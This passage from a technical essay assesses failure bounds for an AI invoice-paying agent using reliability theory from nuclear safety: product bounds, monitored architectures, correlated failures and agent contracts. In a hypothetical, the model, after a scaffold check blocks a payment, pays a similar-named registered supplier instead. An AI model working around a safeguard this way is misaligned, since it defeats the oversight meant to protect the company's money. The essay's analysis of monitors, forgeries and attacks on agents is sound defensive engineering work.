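Suppose the company tests 3,000 runs drawn from its ordinary work and finds no wrong payments. With 95% confidence, at most about one run in a thousand contains one. The agent handles 20 invoices a day and no payment exceeds £1,000, so under test conditions the expected daily loss appears to be at most

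> 20 × 0.001 × £1,000 = £20.

But none of the scaffold's checks limits a run to one payment. A single forgery could lead the agent to pay £1,000 twenty times in one run, using up the whole day's allowance. By the union bound, the chance of at least one harmful run in a day is at most 2%, so the expected daily loss could be as high as 2% of £20,000, or £400. To lower that to £20, the scaffold must also refuse a second payment in the same run. That rule is easy to enforce and prove, so we assume from here on that the company adds it.

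The payment limits also lower the bound on expected loss. If the scaffold had no limits and the account held £500,000, one bad run could empty the account, so the same test results would allow an expected loss of £10,000 a day.

Over a year of 250 working days, the bound on the expected loss is £5,000 and the worst case is £5 million. The company might use the smaller figure to decide whether the agent is worth running, and the larger one to decide how much insurance to buy. The smaller figure depends on the test conditions. If a criminal finds a forgery that always works, the agent could lose £20,000 every day until somebody notices, but no more than that in a day.

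If an agent passes work to three helpers, each with its own cap of £20,000, they could lose £60,000 between them. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes explicit limits on an agent's resources and time, with conservation laws for delegated work. For the invoice agent, such a law would require the helpers' caps to add up to no more than £20,000.

### The trouble with multiplying failure rates

A cap doesn't make failures less frequent. To make harmful failures less frequent, engineers often add a second component that can prevent the harm when the first one fails. Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of an early 1990s assessment of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant.

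Sizewell B has two systems, each of which can shut down the reactor alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on at most one in a thousand demands (events that call for a shutdown). The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. The reactor fails to shut down on a demand only if both systems fail.

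The probability that both systems fail on the same demand is the product of their failure rates only if their failures are independent. They usually aren't, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each system then has a failure rate of 10^-3. Even if nothing else connects their failures, both fail on one hard demand in a hundred, or 10^-4 of all demands. This is a hundred times the 10^-6 that independence would give.

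In general, the joint failure rate is the product of the two systems' failure rates plus the covariance of their chances of failure across demands. Assessors rarely know the covariance, so the two separate rates aren't enough to calculate the joint rate.

### The product bound

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by describing the simple system with a different number. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and let pB be the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

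1. The whole system fails only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of a system failure is at most the probability that A fails *and* B is imperfect.
3. B was either perfect or imperfect before this demand arrived. Once we know pA and pB, seeing A fail on this demand tells us nothing more about which it was, so the two probabilities multiply.

Therefore,

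> P(the system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB.

Step 2 makes the very cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails on every demand where A fails, so the covariance drops out of the bound. Hard demands may well cause both systems to fail, but the bound already covers the worst case of such joint failures.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, use two urns to explain how B can have a probability of imperfection when it either has a fault or doesn't. The first urn contains every demand the system could face, with black balls for those on which A fails. The second contains every program that the same kind of team could have written for B with the same methods, with black balls for the imperfect ones. Building the system draws one ball from the second urn, each demand draws one from the first, and the draws don't affect each other.

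"Perfect" here means that B never causes the critical failure, not that it meets its specification. A program with a flawless proof can still be imperfect, because its specification may be wrong. A proof therefore supports choosing a small pB, but never zero. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10^-2 to 10^-4 credible for a thoroughly verified component.

### Harm A with and without an attacker

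The invoice agent has the same structure for harm A, payment to an unregistered payee. The model is the complex component, and the scaffold's check against the register is the simple one. The check can only block payments, so the agent is what Littlewood and Rushby call a monitored architecture. They derive the same product for this architecture, plus an allowance for anything the two components share.

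Testers can measure pA from the scaffold's log by counting runs in which the model tried to pay an unregistered payee, including the attempts that the scaffold refused. Suppose they bound this rate at 10^-3. The engineers have proved that the check works, but they have some doubt about the code that parses the model's output and about whether the agent has another route to the bank. They put the chance of any such flaw at 1%. The bound is then

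> 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5 per run.

Showing this by testing the whole agent would take about 300,000 clean runs instead of 3,000.

The figure of 10^-5 is an average over two cases. There is a 99% chance that the check is perfect and harm A never happens, and a 1% chance that the check has a flaw, in which case harm A could happen in up to one run in a thousand, or about five times a year. Because harm A is impossible unless the check is flawed, the chance that it happens at all stays below 1%, however long the agent runs. If each run instead had an independent 10^-5 chance of harm A, the chance of at least one occurrence in a year's 5,000 runs would be 4.9%.

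Now suppose an attacker can make the model output anything. Then pA is 1, and the bound becomes

> 1 × 10^-2 = 10^-2.

The test results no longer help, and only the doubt about the check remains. This is the worst-case argument with a probability assigned to one of its assumptions being false. That probability also covers an attacker who knows of a flaw and steers the model to it, since the attack requires a flaw to exist.

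However, the engineers' 1% is too low for hostile inputs if they considered only ordinary ones when they chose it. A check that handles every ordinary payee's name correctly may still mishandle a name containing a character that only an attacker would use. A capable attacker, or a capable model, may also find a route to the bank that the engineers never considered.

### Doubts that go together

The product bound holds for known values of pA and pB, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be related. If the model keeps trying to pay unregistered payees, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the task, and so trust the register check less.

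Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers were careful, in which case pA and pB are both zero, or careless, in which case pA is 0.002 and pB is 0.02. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 10^-5. But the average of the product is half of 0.002 × 0.02, or 2 × 10^-5, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by half.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that such a connection has only one sound basis, the possibility of a fault common to both components, such as a misunderstood requirement. They give that possibility its own probability, C, and assume that the system is certain to fail if the fault exists. The bound becomes approximately

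> C + PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average values. They suggest 10^-5 for C, following British nuclear guidance that discourages any lower claim about common faults. With 10^-3 and 10^-2 for the other two, the result is 2 × 10^-5. Reducing both of those to 10^-4 would make their product 10^-8, but the total would still be slightly above 10^-5.

For the invoice agent, C is probably much larger. A fraudster might persuade an employee to change a supplier's bank details in the register. The model would then have no evidence of fraud, and the check would pass. This isn't strictly harm A, because the account is on the register, but it is what the company wanted the register to prevent. If the company puts this risk at one in a thousand, it gains almost nothing from a better model or a more thorough proof, and should instead improve how staff confirm new bank details.

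Littlewood and Rushby describe another method, which they credit to Littlewood and Povyakalo and summarize as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". It makes no assumption about how the beliefs are related. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10^-4 and 90% confident that pB is below 10^-4 can be 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below 10^-8.

This gives a confidence bound, not an expected value. Zhao and colleagues describe an assessor who is 95% confident that A's failure rate is below 10^-5 and 95% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 1%. The best guaranteed limit on the *expected* failure rate is about 5%, because the assessor's remaining 5% of belief could all be in the case where both numbers are 1. If the assessor is also certain that A's rate is at most 10^-3 and B's chance of imperfection is at most 10%, the limit drops to about 5 × 10^-6.

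The £20 figure has the same weakness. If the company reads "95% confidence" as its own degree of belief, the other 5% might in the worst case be a belief that every invoice leads to a £1,000 loss. The expected loss would then be

> 0.95 × £20 + 0.05 × £20,000 = £1,019 a day.

The company can solve most of this problem if it is sure of an upper limit on the failure rate. The 3,000 clean runs make a rate above 1% almost impossible under test conditions, and with a 1% limit the result is £29.

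### The cost of false alarms

A check that blocks harmful actions can also block harmless ones. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the two costs. Leaving out faults in anything the components share, the risk of a monitored system is at most

> (cost of a missed failure) × FA × PB + (cost of a false alarm) × (rate of false alarms).

FA is the rate at which the main component fails. A better model reduces the first term but not the second, because only the monitor can raise a false alarm.

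If a payment to an unregistered payee costs £1,000, the expected cost per run is up to £1 without the check and 1p with it. If the check also refuses 2% of genuine invoices, because a supplier writes "Ltd" on its invoices and "Limited" on the register, and each refusal takes up £5 of staff time, that adds 10p per run. The check is still well worth having, but most of the remaining cost comes from false alarms.

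False alarms are far more serious when the response to them is dangerous. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and triggered an automatic reset. The aircraft really was rolling that fast because it had stalled, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as its designers intended, so a proof of its code would not have revealed the problem.

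Suppressing false alarms can also be dangerous. Two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel over Europe in 2005, although there was plenty in other tanks. A separate component was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored that component's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added that condition to prevent false alarms.

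### Evidence that a check is nearly perfect

Testing can do little to show that a simple component is perfect, because a program that fails once in a trillion demands will also pass any practical test. Zhao and colleagues found in earlier work that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an unlimited number of tests without a failure need not raise an assessor's confidence in perfection.

They therefore define a component as quasi-perfect if its failure rate is at most some tiny number ε. If pB is now the probability that B is *not* quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

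> ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

With ε = 10^-7, pA = 10^-5 and pB = 10^-2, the bound is about 2 × 10^-7. The extra term roughly doubles it, but clean tests can now reduce pB. One of their examples starts from the Knight and Leveson experiment, in which 6 of 27 programs never failed, and sets ε at one in a million. After 100,000 clean tests, the upper limit on pB falls only from 78% to 74%. After ten million, it is 0.014%.

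The register check is ordinary code, so ten million tests of it, at a millisecond each, would take less than three hours. Running that many tests on a language model would be expensive.

This extension does not protect against attackers, though, because an attacker who finds an input that the check mishandles can use it every time. To protect against attackers, the company needs the original claim that no such input exists.

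The product bound assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) shows that this assumption remains cautious when assessors update the calculation after tests in which neither component fails, but may become optimistic after other results. For example, if A fails once and B prevents the harm, the assumption implies that B is perfect. The first time the register check refused a bad payment, the company would conclude that the check had no flaws. The company should record which component failed in each run, and should not treat a refused payment as proof that the check is perfect.

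### Contracts that form a chain

Some safety claims need several conditions to hold in sequence. Engineers can give each stage a contract, which pairs an assumption about the stage's input with a guarantee about its output. If each stage's guarantee implies the next stage's assumption, the contracts form a chain.

With a language model in the chain, the guarantees usually hold only with some probability. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the share of runs in which the guarantee holds *or the assumption fails*. This can mislead a careless reader, because if the assumption holds in only 10% of runs and the guarantee fails in half of those, the system still satisfies the contract 95% of the time. The company therefore also needs to know how often the assumption holds.

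Bensalem and colleagues propose a chain of three layers and illustrate it with a robot that visits residents in a care home. The user layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies, and rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The operational layer then checks the current situation and cancels a visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer supervises the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor. The robot is safe only if the guarantees of all three layers hold.

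If the three layers succeed with probabilities pU, pO and pF, the union bound gives

> P(safe) ≥ pU + pO + pF − 2.

With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, this is 0.77. The chain rule of probability gives an exact figure,

> P(safe) = pU × (pO given U) × (pF given U and O),

where each layer's probability is for the runs in which the earlier layers succeeded. Those may be easier runs, because the user layer has already removed some bad plans. With 0.94 and 0.96 for the later layers, the result is 0.857. Neither formula assumes independence.

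The paper also derives a bound of 0.83 by adding the probability of each pair of layers failing together to the first formula. This is an upper bound, though the paper calls it a lower bound. When all three layers fail, the formula subtracts that run three times and adds it back three times, so it counts the run as safe. The paper's exact calculation from the same figures gives 0.826, which is below the supposed lower bound. Adding only two of the three pairs gives a valid lower bound of 0.81. The two exact results, 0.826 and 0.857, also disagree, because the example's joint failure rates and conditional probabilities can't both describe the same robot. These errors don't affect the chain rule.

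Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are necessary, because each needs information that becomes available at a different time. Nobody can know whether Room 15 will be free before the robot sets off, or whether someone will step in front of it before it moves. This argument is convincing for robots, but the invoice agent may need only two stages, because a payment has no physical path for a functional layer to supervise. One stage would cover the request, and the other would cover the state of the register, the deliveries and the day's total.

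They also answer the objection that safety should be trained into the model by saying that training and contracts complement each other. They answer the objection that three checks are slow by saying that the design is for agents that have time to plan. They concede that the architecture doesn't guarantee usefulness, since a layer could block everything. They agree that yes-or-no guarantees are better where possible, but consider them ill-defined for a whole system that contains a random model. The daily cap is a counterexample to that last point, because it is a yes-or-no claim about the whole agent that holds for every output.

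They see three open problems. The first is estimating the probabilities from runs whose steps depend on each other. Testers can largely avoid this by counting each complete run as one trial. The second is what happens when an assumption is slightly false. They would like a small violation to weaken the guarantee only a little, but that requires a way to measure distance between meanings, which nobody has. The third is extending the contracts to several agents, where one agent can mislead another with a message that contains no obviously malicious instruction.

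If the company changes its model, the structure of the contracts survives but the probabilities don't, so it has to measure them again.

### Contracts between agents that share a model

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies contracts to individual agents. An agent must never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one if it recovers quickly enough. The agent satisfies its contract if two conditions each hold with probability at least p: it breaks no hard constraints, and its soft score recovers within k steps whenever it drops more than δ below a perfect score. In this definition, δ is a tolerance, not a measure of the strength of the evidence, although Bensalem and colleagues describe 1 − δ as a confidence level.

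For two agents in a chain, Bhardwaj multiplies their probabilities of success by the probability that the handoff goes well. This requires that, given a good handoff, the second agent's success is independent of what happened inside the first.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested that assumption on 18,000 retail and financial tasks and scored the results with ordinary code. When both agents used the same small model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures. Choosing that model from a different company made no further significant difference, although Bhardwaj et al. had predicted before the experiment that it would.

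Shared failures help in a chain where every agent must succeed, because the same number of individual failures spoils fewer tasks, but they are harmful when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If two agents fail equally often and have the 90% overlap, each fails about 95% of the time that the other does. Two such agents that each missed one forgery in a thousand would both miss about 0.95 in a thousand, rather than the one in a million expected if they failed independently. The overlap could be different for rare failures, which this experiment didn't measure.

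Assessors can avoid assuming that stages succeed independently, but the resulting guarantee is often weak. For four stages that each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed minimum success rate for the whole chain is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues raise the minimum by measuring how often groups of stages succeed together. With 717 tasks and four stages, data on pairs gave a minimum of 25%, and adding data on groups of three raised it to 41%. They warn against fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence instead, because if that model is wrong, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong answer.

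They prefer evidence from a direct test of the complete system when it is available. The company can run its whole agent, so it has little reason to bound the stages separately unless it wants to know which one to fix.

### Checking the combination

Many companies use a second language model to review an agent's actions. This does not lower the product bound, pA × pB. Such a reviewer always has some chance of approving a bad payment, so the probability that it is imperfect, pB, is 1, which leaves the bound at pA. Measuring how much the reviewer helps requires testing both models together.

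Adding a monitor can also change how the agent behaves. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 forgeries, an agent without the register check tries to pay an unregistered fraudster for 5 and pays 1 in a registered supplier's name. With the check, the scaffold blocks the first 5 payments and returns a message that the payee isn't registered. In 2 of those cases, the model then finds a similar name on the register and pays that supplier instead. The check has eliminated payments to unregistered fraudsters (harm A) but tripled wrongful payments to registered suppliers (harm B).

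As with the conformal monitors, the company can either test the agent with every check in place or have the scaffold end the run at the first refusal, so that the check can prevent harmful payments but cannot cause them.

How a check intervenes also matters. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish blocking an action from withholding its result, and point out that some agent frameworks only allow withholding the result. For the invoice agent, that happens after the bank has sent the money. Bhardwaj and colleagues also distinguish checks that refuse an action if the check itself crashes from checks that let the action through. The proofs about the invoice agent hold only if the scaffold refuses the action when a check crashes.

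These are the combined figures for the invoice agent, assuming that the company has also tested 3,000 forged invoices without a payment:

| Harm | Under test conditions | If an attacker controls the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total of wrong payments in a day | Expected value at most about £20 | At most £20,000 |
| Payment to an unregistered payee | At most about 1 run in 100,000 | At most a 1% chance that it is possible at all |
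| Payment of a forged invoice in a registered name | At most about 1 forgery in 1,000 | Possible for every forgery within the limits |

The doubts behind these figures add up. The £20 figure depends on the test bound, which has a 5% chance of error, and on the proof that no run pays more than £1,000. If the company thinks there is a 1% chance that the proof is wrong, it can claim only 94% confidence in the £20. The middle column relies on three test bounds, on the rates of wrong payments, attempts to pay unregistered payees, and forgeries paid. With 95% confidence in each, the company can be only 85% confident that all three are right. To have 95% confidence in all three together, it could compute each at 98.3% confidence, which would raise the £20 to about £27, before allowing for any doubt about the proofs.

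The doubt about the daily cap could be the most expensive. If the cap has a flaw, there may be nothing else in the scaffold to protect the £500,000 in the account. In the worst case, a flaw would lose all of it, so a 1% chance of a flaw would mean an expected loss of £5,000. The company could ask its bank to limit payments from that account to £25,000 a day. As long as the bank's limit works, the expected loss from the same 1% chance would be at most £250 a day.
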